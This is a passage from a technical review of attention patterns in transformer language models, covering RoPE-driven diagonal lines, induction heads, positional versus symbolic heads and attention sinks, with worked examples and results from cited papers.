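| Qwen2.5-7B | 6, 2 | 2,294 | 0.0003 | 0.0075 | 0.0232 |

The last of these is a clear line, at almost 30 times the baseline on documents and about 90 times on random tokens. The first is close to what uniform attention would give on random tokens. So some long-range lines are real effects of position, while others barely stand out from the background.

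Cheng and colleagues conclude that slash-dominance is intrinsic to the model architecture. The random-token test supports a narrower claim, that the lines don't depend on the meaning of the prompt. It can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of training, because the same trained weights process both the random and the ordinary prompts. Separating the two would require a comparison with untrained models.

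Their own theory suggests that training matters. They analysed a small two-layer transformer that learns from examples written as an input followed by its label. They proved that, under certain conditions, a first-layer head learns to put almost all its attention on the previous token, because that is where each label's input is. If the inputs were Δ places before their labels, the same reasoning would put the line at offset Δ. The proof shows that a regularity in the training data can determine the offset of a line drawn by position. It does not show that a real model must form such heads, because it relies on a simplified model whose first-layer queries and keys can use only what all tokens have in common.

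### Why the queries and keys are nearly constant

The explanation requires queries and keys that barely vary, so the researchers measured the share of the queries' total squared length that lies along a single direction, and did the same for the keys. A share of one means that all the vectors point the same way or exactly opposite ways. In each model, the share for either the queries or the keys averaged above 0.9 in slash-dominant heads, higher than the average over all heads. The vectors that enter these heads vary far more, with shares mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so the heads' query and key matrices must remove most of the variation.

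Cheng and colleagues traced this to two causes in the first layer. In Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the token vectors share a large common component, which the query and key matrices pick out. The size of this component varies from token to token by only 4 to 8% for the slash-dominant heads in Gemma's first layer, and by 8 to 34% in Llama3. Qwen2.5-7B instead adds a fixed bias vector to every key. In the first-layer heads they measured, the bias has a length of 109 to 467, while the part of the key that depends on the token averages only 7 to 10. RoPE rotates the bias along with the rest of the key, so the bias, which starts out the same for every token, comes to encode the token's position. The causes are less certain in later layers, where each token's vector already contains information from other tokens.

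The derivation requires both queries and keys to be constant, but in many heads only one of them is close to constant. In head 15 of layer 21 in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the clearest examples, 96% of the queries' squared length lies along one direction, but only 71% of the keys' does. When the keys vary, A and φ depend on the attended token, so a token with an unusual key can get more or less attention than its distance alone would give it. This may be why some scores change so much between documents and random tokens.

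If these heads make little use of content, simplifying their query and key matrices should do little harm. Cheng and colleagues tried this on all the matrices that a few directions could approximate well. In Qwen2.5-7B they removed 6.5% of the query and key parameters, and the average score on a set of long-text tasks stayed at 37.8. In Llama3-8B they removed 5.9%, and the average fell from 38.6 to 38.0. But scores on the programming tasks in the set fell much more, from 49.3 to 36.0 in Llama3 and from 63.7 to 57.1 in Qwen, so at least some of the variation they discarded was useful.

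### Which frequencies matter

*Round and Round We Go*, a 2025 paper by Barbero and colleagues, had already linked diagonal lines to RoPE's high frequencies. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, it found that models such as Gemma-7B use the high frequencies to build heads that attend by position and the low frequencies to carry meaning. This fits the example above, where the fastest pair made the line narrow. A slowly turning pair gives neighbouring distances almost the same value, so it can't pick out one of them.

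Cheng and colleagues tested the idea by dividing the frequencies into high, medium and low groups, disabling the rotation for a few pairs in one group at a time, and measuring the slash score again.

| Model | Layer, head | Offset | Unchanged | High disabled | Medium disabled | Low disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0, 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Llama3-8B | 14, 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
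| Qwen2.5-7B | 21, 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0, 5 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.062 | 0.149 | 0.188 |
| Gemma-7B | 19, 13 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

In the first three heads, disabling a few high frequencies almost erased the line, while disabling the other groups made little difference. The researchers attribute the line to medium frequencies as well as high ones, but the effect of medium frequencies in the table is modest at best, though somewhat larger for the Qwen head at offset 2. Their explanation does not cover the last row, where all three changes lowered the score by the same amount.

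For the long-range lines, disabling high frequencies again lowered the scores, but disabling medium ones often raised them. In one Qwen head with a line at offset 1,685, disabling the medium frequencies raised the score from 0.0036 to 0.0103. This can happen in a sum of cosines, because a pair whose cosine is near its minimum at some distance weakens the line there.

### Lines from neighbouring tokens that are similar

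Yang and colleagues reach a similar explanation by assuming only that neighbouring tokens have similar queries and keys, rather than that all tokens have the same ones. If the query and key each change by at most ε from one token to the next, then moving one step down and one step right in the map changes the score by at most Cε, where C is the length of the longest query plus the length of the longest key.

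The proof has two steps. First, moving both tokens forward by one place leaves the distance between them unchanged, so RoPE applies the same relative rotation. Second, any change in the score must come from the small change in the query or key, which rotation cannot enlarge because it preserves length. The score is therefore almost the same from one cell of a diagonal to the next, a property known as shift-invariance.

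The result explains why diagonals can be smooth, but not why one is brighter than the others. A map in which every score is equal is also shift-invariant, and it has no line. The bound also limits the change over only a single step. Over 100 steps the score could change by up to 100 times as much, so a line may fade or break later in the text.

Yang and colleagues separated the effect of RoPE from that of similar queries in one head. Neighbouring queries in this head have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and the attention map shows a smooth diagonal. When the researchers switched off RoPE, the diagonal remained but was broken into segments and crossed by vertical streaks. When they left RoPE on and reshuffled some of the queries, which lowered the similarity to 0.97, scattered bright points appeared over the diagonal.

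They concluded that a clean line needs both RoPE and smoothly changing queries. The rough diagonal that remained without RoPE shows that RoPE was not the only thing directing attention to nearby tokens in this head. Neighbouring tokens may have had similar content, or earlier layers may have passed on information about position.

### Why some lines repeat

Some maps show several parallel diagonals at regular intervals. Yang and colleagues explain these by a single rotary pair, or channel, whose values are much larger than the rest. The score is then close to one cosine, which returns to its peak after every full turn. With the usual RoPE frequencies, the distance between lines is

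```
spacing:  T = 2π/θₘ = 2π · c^(2m/d)
```

where m is the number of the channel, counted from zero, d is the dimension of the query, and c is a constant called the base. In Qwen2.5, c is 1,000,000 and d is 128. For channel 2, the exponent is 4/128, and 1,000,000 to that power is 1.54, so the lines are 2π × 1.54 ≈ 9.7 tokens apart. Other spacings are:

| Base | Channel | Tokens between lines |
|---|---|---|
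| 1,000,000 | 2 | 9.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 18.5 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 15.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 2,650,000 |

To test the formula, the researchers took a key with one dominant slow channel from a head that showed a single diagonal. They moved the large values to faster channels and recomputed the map. Parallel lines appeared, closer together for faster channels and for the smaller base, as the formula predicts. The lines faded at long distances, which the researchers attributed to queries and keys becoming less alike.

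The paper labels the original channel 124 and gives its period as about 2.4 million tokens. But a query with 128 numbers has only 64 channels, and putting m = 124 into the formula gives a period of about 2.6 trillion tokens. The printed period makes sense only if 124 refers to one of the 128 individual numbers. Qwen2.5 pairs number 124 with number 60 to form channel 60, which has a period of about 2.65 million tokens, close to the printed value.

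On either reading, the period of channel 60 is too long to produce a second line in any practical prompt, or even the first one. The channel's cosine changes by less than 0.01 over 3,000 tokens, so it gives all of them nearly the same score. The sharp diagonal in the original map must come from something else, such as the faster channels or differences between the keys.

The two 2026 papers qualify Barbero and colleagues' account by adding that high-frequency channels produce a clean diagonal only if queries and keys vary little. Yang and colleagues argue that diagonals need not come only from high frequencies, since similar queries and keys are enough to make scores shift-invariant. But shift-invariance alone does not produce a narrow line, and Cheng and colleagues' tests suggest that high frequencies usually do.

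A dominant channel that rotates slowly can produce a vertical line instead of a diagonal. If the queries also barely change, a token that scores high in one row also scores high in the next. Yang and colleagues found an example in which one low-frequency channel carried about 51% of the total channel weight at the bright column. Similar queries can therefore accompany either kind of line, and the dominant frequencies help determine which one appears.

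### Repeated lines as a side effect

If the repeated lines come from RoPE's rotation, stopping the rotation from repeating should remove them. Du, Huang and colleagues (*WavePrune*, 2026) did this by letting each channel contribute to the score only within its first full turn. They studied a head in Qwen3-8B that attends mainly to the previous token but also shows many fainter lines further from the diagonal, which they named "ghost" sub-diagonals. With this limit, the ghost lines disappeared and the line at offset 1 remained.

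In the three-pair example, the 90° pair completes a turn in 4 tokens and the 30° pair in 12, so with the limit neither contributes at distance 13. The score there falls from 3 to −1 while the score at distance 1 stays at 6, so the weight at distance 1 rises from 0.76 to 0.80.

Du and colleagues also prove that ghost lines are unavoidable when all queries are the same and all keys are the same. For any gap, however small, infinitely many other offsets have scores within that gap of the highest score. Those offsets may be extremely far apart, so the proof can't be used to predict how many ghost lines will appear for a prompt of ordinary length.

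Removing the repetition raised the average score on HELMET, a benchmark for long prompts, in four of five models. Qwen3-8B improved the most, from 35.7 to 40.0. The score of the fifth model, Llama3.1-8B, fell from 38.2 to 35.2. The repeated part of the rotation seems to have mostly interfered with the four models that improved. Llama3.1-8B evidently relied on some of it or had learned to compensate for it.

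This is stronger evidence for the role of position encoding than the random-token test, because the researchers changed the encoding itself and saw lines vanish. It also casts doubt on the idea that every line exists to carry information over a fixed distance. In Qwen2.5-7B, one first-layer head passes Cheng and colleagues' long-range threshold at about 50 offsets between 917 and 3,695. One line would be enough for a head that carries information over one particular distance, whereas a sum of repeating cosines would naturally produce many.

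### Previous-token lines without RoPE

RoPE can't be the only source of diagonals, because GPT-2 has them and, like BERT, uses position vectors instead. In the smallest version of GPT-2, 69 of the 144 heads give more average attention to the sub-diagonal at offset 1 than to any other diagonal, although most of these lines are weak.

Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share the same one, hardly affects the model's output or the maps of its main previous-token heads. The obvious explanation, that a head looks up the position vector just before its own, therefore doesn't account for these heads. They must get the exact order of nearby tokens from somewhere else.

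Much of the position information comes from the causal mask. Some early heads spread their attention over all the tokens the mask allows. Each token can attend to one more token than the previous one could, so the outputs of these heads differ slightly from position to position. Later layers can use these differences as a signal of order. Blocking every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in the first four layers disrupts the diagonal in a later head, even with the original position vectors in place.

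The early previous-token heads use this signal in an indirect way. They give higher scores to later tokens, and the mask removes every token after the current one. They also give a lower score to the current token itself, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. In "The old dog chased a cat", suppose the scores in the row for "chased" rise from 1 for "The" to 6 for "cat":

| Token | Score by position | After the mask | After lowering the current token | Weight |
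|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| old | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| dog | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.61 |
| chased | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.08 |
| a | 5 | removed | removed | 0 |
| cat | 6 | removed | removed | 0 |

In these early heads, the previous token gets about twice as much attention as all the others together. In one fifth-layer head, the ratio is about 100 to 1. That head's scores have a bright line at offset 1 even before the mask applies, and it appears to produce this line by combining the outputs of at least six earlier heads. It works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row, so even this regular line depends partly on content.

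The lines in GPT-2 still reflect token order, but the model computes that order over several layers. A test that alters only the position encoding could therefore miss a line that is entirely positional. The same process might explain the rough diagonal that Yang and colleagues saw after switching off RoPE in a single head, since the earlier layers still had RoPE and a causal mask.

### Heads that the explanation leaves out

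The case for position is strongest for heads whose queries and keys are nearly constant and whose line lies within four tokens of the diagonal. About 90% of the heads in Llama3-8B did not meet Cheng and colleagues' threshold, and in many of these, attention depends on the tokens' content. Yang and colleagues describe heads whose queries change sharply from one token to the next and whose bright points jump around the map, often because the heads retrieve a relevant detail from far back in the text. In such a head, the sum of cosines still gives the score, but A and φ differ for every pair of tokens, so the frequencies alone predict very little.

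Offsets from 5 to 499 are also largely unexplored. Cheng and colleagues left them out because related words tend to be near each other, so the score at these distances mixes meaning with position. In a graph prompt with 73 node tokens, offsets between nodes are at most 72, so a skewed line sink more than four tokens from the diagonal would fall in this range. Llama-2-7B uses RoPE, so position could cause such a line, but testing this would require measuring the queries and keys of the heads that produce it.

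Diagonals can also depend on the content of the input. If a passage occurs twice, a head that matches each token with its earlier copy, or with the token after that copy, attends across a fixed distance throughout the repetition. This diagonal looks like one produced by RoPE, but its offset changes when the distance between the two copies changes.

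## Diagonals produced by matching repeated content

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "induction heads" for heads that match tokens with their earlier copies. If a text contains "cup fern" and "cup" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "fern" and makes the model more likely to output "fern" next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identify these heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where grammar and meaning can't help. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the previous copy of the current token and raise the probability of that token.

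### Two heads in sequence

The match needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector, so the vector at "fern" encodes both "fern" and the "cup" before it. In the later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the predecessor information and its queries from the current token. When "cup" appears again, its query matches the key at "fern", and the head passes "fern" on to the output.

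The previous-token head produces the sub-diagonal at offset 1, which depends only on token order. But the induction head can't find its match without that head's output, so its comparison of content also depends on sequential information.

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, 2025) tested this dependence by training small GPT-2 models with weaker or stronger position vectors. They measured the share of attention that falls on the tokens an induction head should attend to. Among the heads they classed as induction heads, the average share rose from 0.0024 at normal strength to 0.0055 at double strength. Part of the rise may come from selection, because the number of qualifying heads fell from 20 to 13. These are weak induction heads, since evenly spread attention would give about 0.0007.

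### Identical maps with different causes

When a block of L tokens occurs twice in a row, each token in the second copy is L places after the same token in the first. An induction head attends to the token after that earlier occurrence, so its attention forms a diagonal at offset L − 1. The maps below compare an induction head with a positional head that always attends three places back. Both attend to the first token when they have no other target, as induction heads in small models tend to do.

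```
block of four          block of three         block of three
(both heads)           (induction head)       (positional head)
cup   1 . . . . . . .  cup   1 . . . . .      cup   1 . . . . .
fern  1 . . . . . . .  fern  1 . . . . .      fern  1 . . . . .
rail  1 . . . . . . .  rail  1 . . . . .      rail  1 . . . . .
moon  1 . . . . . . .  cup   . 1 . . . .      cup   1 . . . . .
cup   . 1 . . . . . .  fern  . . 1 . . .      fern  . 1 . . . .
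fern  . . 1 . . . . .  rail  . . . 1 . .      rail  . . 1 . . .
rail  . . . 1 . . . .
moon  . . . . 1 . . .
```

When the repeated block is four tokens long, the induction head and the positional head produce exactly the same map, and both have a slash score of 1 at offset 3. Shortening the block to three tokens moves the induction head's line to offset 2, while the positional head's line stays at offset 3. A line's offset and sharpness are therefore not enough to determine its cause, but changing the distance between the copies can reveal it.

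Induction lines in real models can be as bright as positional ones. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores of 0.87 to 0.98 for eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. The first-layer previous-token line in Gemma-7B falls in the same range.

The usual induction score doesn't separate content matching from a fixed positional pattern either. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) showed each model a sequence of 1,000 tokens twice and averaged the attention at offset 999 over the second copy. A head with a fixed line at offset 999 would score just as well. Mistaking such a head for an induction head is unlikely with a block this long, because even a clear long-range positional line may carry only about 2% of each token's attention. It would be easy with a block of two or three tokens, since many heads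 have positional lines at offsets 1 and 2.

Averaging attention maps over many different documents also helps distinguish induction lines from positional lines, which can look alike in a heatmap of a single prompt. The distance between repeats varies in ordinary text, so induction lines blur in the average while positional lines remain.

### Tables, code and other periodic input

In a table written as text, or in a run of similar lines of code, the same kinds of token recur at regular intervals. Yang and colleagues analyse this case by assuming that queries and keys nearly repeat every L tokens, and that L fits the rotation of the rotary channel that dominates the score:

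```
periodic input:  ‖q(t+L) − q(t)‖ ≤ ε_q   and   ‖k(i+L) − k(i)‖ ≤ ε_k
resonance:       |L·θ − 2πr| ≤ δ         for some whole number r ≥ 1
```

Here θ is the dominant channel's frequency, and ε_q, ε_k and δ are small. The resonance condition means that the channel makes almost a whole number of turns in L tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that moving either the query or the key by L places then hardly changes the score:

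```
|s(t+L, i) − s(t, i)| ≤ C₁(ε_q + ε_k) + C₂δ
|s(t, i+L) − s(t, i)| ≤ C₃(ε_q + ε_k) + C₄δ
```

When attention matches content that repeats every L tokens, the map repeats every L rows and columns. In a table whose rows are L tokens long, for example, if each entry attends to the one above it, it also attends to those further up the same column, which produces parallel diagonal lines at offsets L, 2L, 3L and so on.

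In Qwen2.5, channel 2 turns once every 9.7 tokens. A table row of 29 tokens is therefore within about 1° of three full turns, while a row of 34 tokens is about three and a half. If channel 2 dominates the score, then with 34-token rows a score that peaks at one table row would be near its lowest at the row above. Resonance matters only when the query or the key moves alone. If both move on by L places, the distance between them stays the same, so the score repeats at any frequency. A single line at offset L can therefore continue down the map without resonance, but the lines at 2L and 3L may be weaker.

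The proof has a gap. It bounds the change in the dominant channel and absorbs the other channels into the constants, but those channels can change the score even when ε_q, ε_k and δ are all zero. The bound needs another term, which is small only if the other channels contribute little to the score. Yang and colleagues name lines of code and data records as typical cases, but the main paper reports no experiment testing this result.

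A single rotary channel produces parallel lines with the same spacing in any text, whereas a table produces lines spaced one table row apart. If each row were ten tokens long, the table's lines would nearly coincide with those from channel 2, and distinguishing them would require changing the row length. A graph prompt that describes every node with the same template is periodic in the same way as a table.

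### Measuring positional and symbolic heads

Swapping tokens is a more general way to separate position from content. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional on a given input if each position keeps its attention score when the tokens are swapped, and symbolic if each token carries its score to its new position. They prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly, because a score that depends on neither the token nor the position must be the same everywhere. A head with RoPE must act positionally if its keys are identical, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that keys or queries barely vary in slash-dominant heads.

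To measure the two behaviours, the researchers swap two parts of the input and compare the attention each place receives before and after. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the two pairs of weights. The symbolic score is the same, except that it reverses the original pair first. The final scores average over many swaps, and swaps between places with very different weights count for more. Some possible results of one swap are:

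| Behaviour | Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention stays in place | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Attention follows the token | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Attention is even | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Whether an induction head counts as symbolic or positional depends on what the researcher swaps. In "cup fern rail moon cup", the last token attends to "fern", whose vector records that "cup" came before it. If the researcher swaps the vectors of "fern" and "moon" just before they enter the head, attention follows the "fern" vector to its new position, and the head counts as symbolic. Swapping the two words in the prompt instead puts "moon" after "cup", so attention stays on the second position and the head counts as positional. The formal definition is based on swapping vectors, so it classifies induction heads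 as symbolic. Swapping whole phrases in the prompt, so that "cup fern" moves together, would also classify them as symbolic.

### Number and letter tasks

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compares the two kinds of head on tasks with the same structure. In the number task, each number points to the token that many places back. In "k r m t 3 1", the final 1 leads to the 3, which leads to "r". In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and if the second is a letter, it points to the earlier pair that starts with that letter. In "k4 r2 m7 gr fg", "fg" leads to "gr", which leads to "r2".

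For each task, the researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with RoPE and one head per layer, using 17-token sequences that required one to four steps. Accuracy peaked only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The letter model used only symbolic heads. The number model used positional heads to take the steps and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. It learned one-step problems first and longer ones later, as more positional heads formed, whereas the letter model learned all lengths at about the same time.

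The positional heads in the number task need not produce a diagonal. The token 3 attends three places back and the token 1 attends one place back, so the bright cell's distance from the main diagonal varies from row to row. The keys carry only position, but the query depends on the token and sets the distance. The regularity of a map therefore doesn't reliably distinguish positional heads from induction heads, which can have regular maps too.

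The two mechanisms also handle longer inputs differently. The researchers lengthened the inputs by adding tokens before the part that held the answer, which left the steps unchanged. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length, while the number model could handle almost no extra length.

To explain this, Urrutia and colleagues constructed a simple head with a single rotary frequency for each task. They then derived an upper limit on the gap between the highest and second-highest scores for an input of n tokens:

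```
number task:  gap ≤ min(1 − cos θ, 2π²/n²)
letter task:  gap ≤ 1 − cos(ω − nθ),   with ω = 2π / (number of letters)
```

In the number task, each distance corresponds to an angle on one circle. With more distances, some of the angles must be closer together, which makes it harder to single one out. In the letter task, each letter has its own angle, and a slow rotation disturbs it only gradually. With eight letters and frequencies taken from the trained models (0.8 and 0.0027), going from 17 to 100 tokens lowers the limit from 0.068 to 0.002 for numbers, but only from 0.26 to 0.13 for letters.

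The constructed heads are only a rough guide to the trained ones. With these values, the limit for the letter task reaches zero at about 291 tokens, but the trained model was still over 90% accurate at that length. The trained model can use many frequencies, not just one.

With reasoning switched off, three commercial language models showed a similar contrast on one-step versions of the tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers, first for the number task and then for the letter task.

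| Length of list | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.80 |

This is weaker evidence about attention heads, because it covers only the models' answers. The researchers also included only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16, but set no minimum for the number task. Longer lists may also have required counting further back, which would make the number task harder for any mechanism.

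### What happens without induction heads

Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and measuring the change in the model's output. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes one method, which sets the head's output to zero but leaves its queries, keys and attention weights unchanged. The diagonal therefore stays on the attention map even though the head no longer affects the model's output.

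In 2022, Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence that induction heads help small models use earlier text, but mainly correlational evidence for large ones. Later ablations cover larger models. Bajaj and colleagues gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. They then measured the probability of the word that had come after it in the list. These are the results for the versions trained to follow instructions:

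| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0430 | 0.0142 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0042 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0035 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |

Removing 100 random heads raised the probability in all of these models, so the drop from removing induction heads is not just due to general damage. Llama had little preference for the next word to begin with. The probabilities are low throughout, probably because one repeated word is a weak cue. In a more demanding test, Llama and Qwen had to reproduce lists of 14 letters after seeing examples. Removing induction heads again did more harm than removing random ones.

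Removing induction heads can have a much larger effect when a task consists mainly of repeating patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences, while a model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected pattern recognition, but removing more than three effectively disabled it. Testing one head at a time can therefore miss a function that several heads share.

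Copying repeated content also depends on components other than induction heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced copying about as much as removing the top induction head, or more. In the smallest model, the loss was 2.16 for the block and 1.41 for the head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. Removing function-vector heads did more harm when a model had to learn a task from a few examples. Induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens in a text, once the researchers had removed enough of them.

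## The view that sinks and the main diagonal switch heads off

Many attention heads are useful only at certain tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a first-layer head in Gemma-7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and has almost no effect elsewhere. Its attention weights must still sum to one at those other tokens, so it has to attend to something. Vertical lines and main diagonals may be two ways of placing this attention without moving information between tokens.

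### Attention that produces almost no output

Take "The old dog chased a cat" again, with the same value vectors for its first four words: (0, 1), (1, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 2). Many language models put a beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS, before the text. Suppose that BOS has a short value vector, (0.1, 0). The output for "chased" then depends on where its attention goes:

| Attention from "chased" | Output | Length of output |
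|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to each of the five visible tokens | (1.02, 0.80) | 1.30 |
| All to itself | (0, 2) | 2.00 |
| 0.96 to BOS, 0.01 to each of the others | (0.15, 0.04) | 0.15 |

When "chased" attends evenly to all the words, the head mixes the other words into it. When "chased" attends only to itself, the head leaves the other words out but still adds a vector of length 2. Attending to BOS comes closest to switching the head off, because the head then adds almost nothing.

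This works only if the sink has a short value vector. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved a limit on its length. If a token receives at least 1 − ε of the attention and the output is no longer than δ, then

```
length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + ε·V) / (1 − ε)
```

where V is the length of the longest value vector. In the example, ε is 0.04, δ is 0.15 and V is 4, so the limit is 0.32, less than a tenth of V. A strong sink with a value vector of ordinary length must therefore be adding something to the tokens that attend to it.

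BOS also needs a much higher score than the other tokens. If there are four other tokens with equal scores, BOS needs a lead of about 4.6 to receive 96% of the attention. With 1,000 other tokens, the same lead would give it only 9%, and it would need a lead of about 10.1 to receive 96%.

### How the first token becomes a sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process text of unlimited length while storing only the most recent tokens. Performance collapsed when the models discarded the first tokens, but keeping those tokens alongside the recent ones let models process up to 4 million tokens. The example above suggests why performance collapsed. Without BOS, "chased" would give each of the four remaining tokens a weight of 0.25, and the output would grow from a length of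 0.15 to 1.60, so the head would change a token it had previously left almost unchanged.

Barbero and colleagues note that researchers had already described this pattern in 2019 as "null attention", and had found a similar "no-op" in BERT.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that sinks appear once a model has trained effectively on enough data. The sink is usually the first token, whether or not that token is BOS. Its key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key would normally limit the attention score, but the sink's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the score is still high. Gu and colleagues compare the sink to a bias because it absorbs attention in every row while adding little to the output.

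The causal mask helps explain why training makes the first token the sink. That token can attend only to itself, whereas later tokens receive averages over several value vectors. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of this difference in Llama-2-7B. Averaging reduces the variance of later tokens' vectors, so the first token stands out. A few neurons in an early feed-forward block respond strongly to it and produce extreme values, which then dominate the attention scores in the next layer. When the researchers stopped a token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a new sink. Increasing the variance of its vector had the same effect, but making the vector longer did not.

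Other work supports parts of this sequence. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found in several model families that the extreme values arise in a single layer and that sinks appear in the next. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, detected a change in the geometry of the token vectors about two to three layers before a sink appears. Editing that geometry weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

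GPT-2 forms sinks differently. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first feed-forward block turns the first position's vector into one with a few very large values. The key matrices pass these values on, and a fixed bias in the queries turns them into a high score for the first position in every row. They tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each by measuring the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

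| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's word vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three largest values set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random values set to zero | 0.563 |

The vertical line in GPT-2 therefore depends on the first position and hardly at all on the word there. Sinks also appear in models without query biases or position vectors, so this circuit can't be universal. If different models produce the same pattern through different mechanisms, the pattern is probably useful to them.

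### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers their vectors can become too similar to distinguish. A head that attends to a sink adds little to this mixing.

Their argument rests on an upper limit for how much a small change to token i at the input can affect token j after L layers:

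```
effect on j of a change to i ≤ Cᴸ · Σ over paths from i to j of (product of link weights)
```

The constant C limits how much any layer can enlarge a change. With one head per layer, a link weight equals the attention weight. When a token links to itself, the link weight is one higher because each layer adds its output to its input vector.

Suppose a two-layer model processes BOS followed by two tokens, a and b. With even attention, a's weight on itself is ½ and b's weight on each token is ⅓. A change to a can reach b in the second layer, with a product of 1½ × ⅓ = 0.50, or in the first, with ⅓ × 1⅓ = 0.44. The limit is their sum times C², or 0.94 × C². If a and b each put 0.9 of their attention on BOS and divide the rest evenly, the two products are 0.055 and 0.053, and the limit falls to 0.11 × C².

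Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma-7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how the other tokens' vectors changed. When they removed BOS, the effect spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. This evidence is imperfect because removing BOS from a model trained with it may disrupt more than the sink. The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They found both in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, about 80% of the heads form strong sinks.

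Súkeník and colleagues showed that dense attention does not always make tokens more alike. Let d be the difference between two tokens' normalised vectors, W the head's combined value and output matrix, and β the size of the incoming vectors relative to the normalised ones. Under simplifying assumptions about how the vectors vary, they proved two conditions:

```
denser attention raises similarity if:   β · mean(dᵀWd) > 0
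denser attention lowers similarity if:   β · mean(dᵀWd) + mean(‖Wd‖²) < 0
```

In the first case, W pushes tokens further apart in the directions in which they already differ. In the second, it pulls them together. Averaging over many tokens weakens either effect. Across four trained models, roughly half the heads met the first condition and few met the second. Replacing the learned weights with even attention made token vectors more alike, although the effect was smaller in GPT2-XL. Over-mixing is therefore a risk in these models, but it alone can't explain why sinks are more common, because the main diagonal would prevent it just as well.

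### Hard and soft switches

Súkeník and colleagues distinguish hard attention switches, which make the head's output zero for some tokens, from soft ones, which only stop those tokens from receiving information from others. Attention to a sink with a zero value vector meets both definitions. The main diagonal is normally only a soft switch, because a token with vector x still receives Wx. For that token, the head acts like part of a feed-forward layer, which also processes each token separately.

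The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, a head can be a hard switch only by using a sink. In their main setting, each token is either a dormant token, which should receive zero, or a copying token, which should receive the content of an earlier token. In principle, a dormant token could avoid the sink by attending either to several tokens whose value vectors cancel or to itself if its own value vector were zero.

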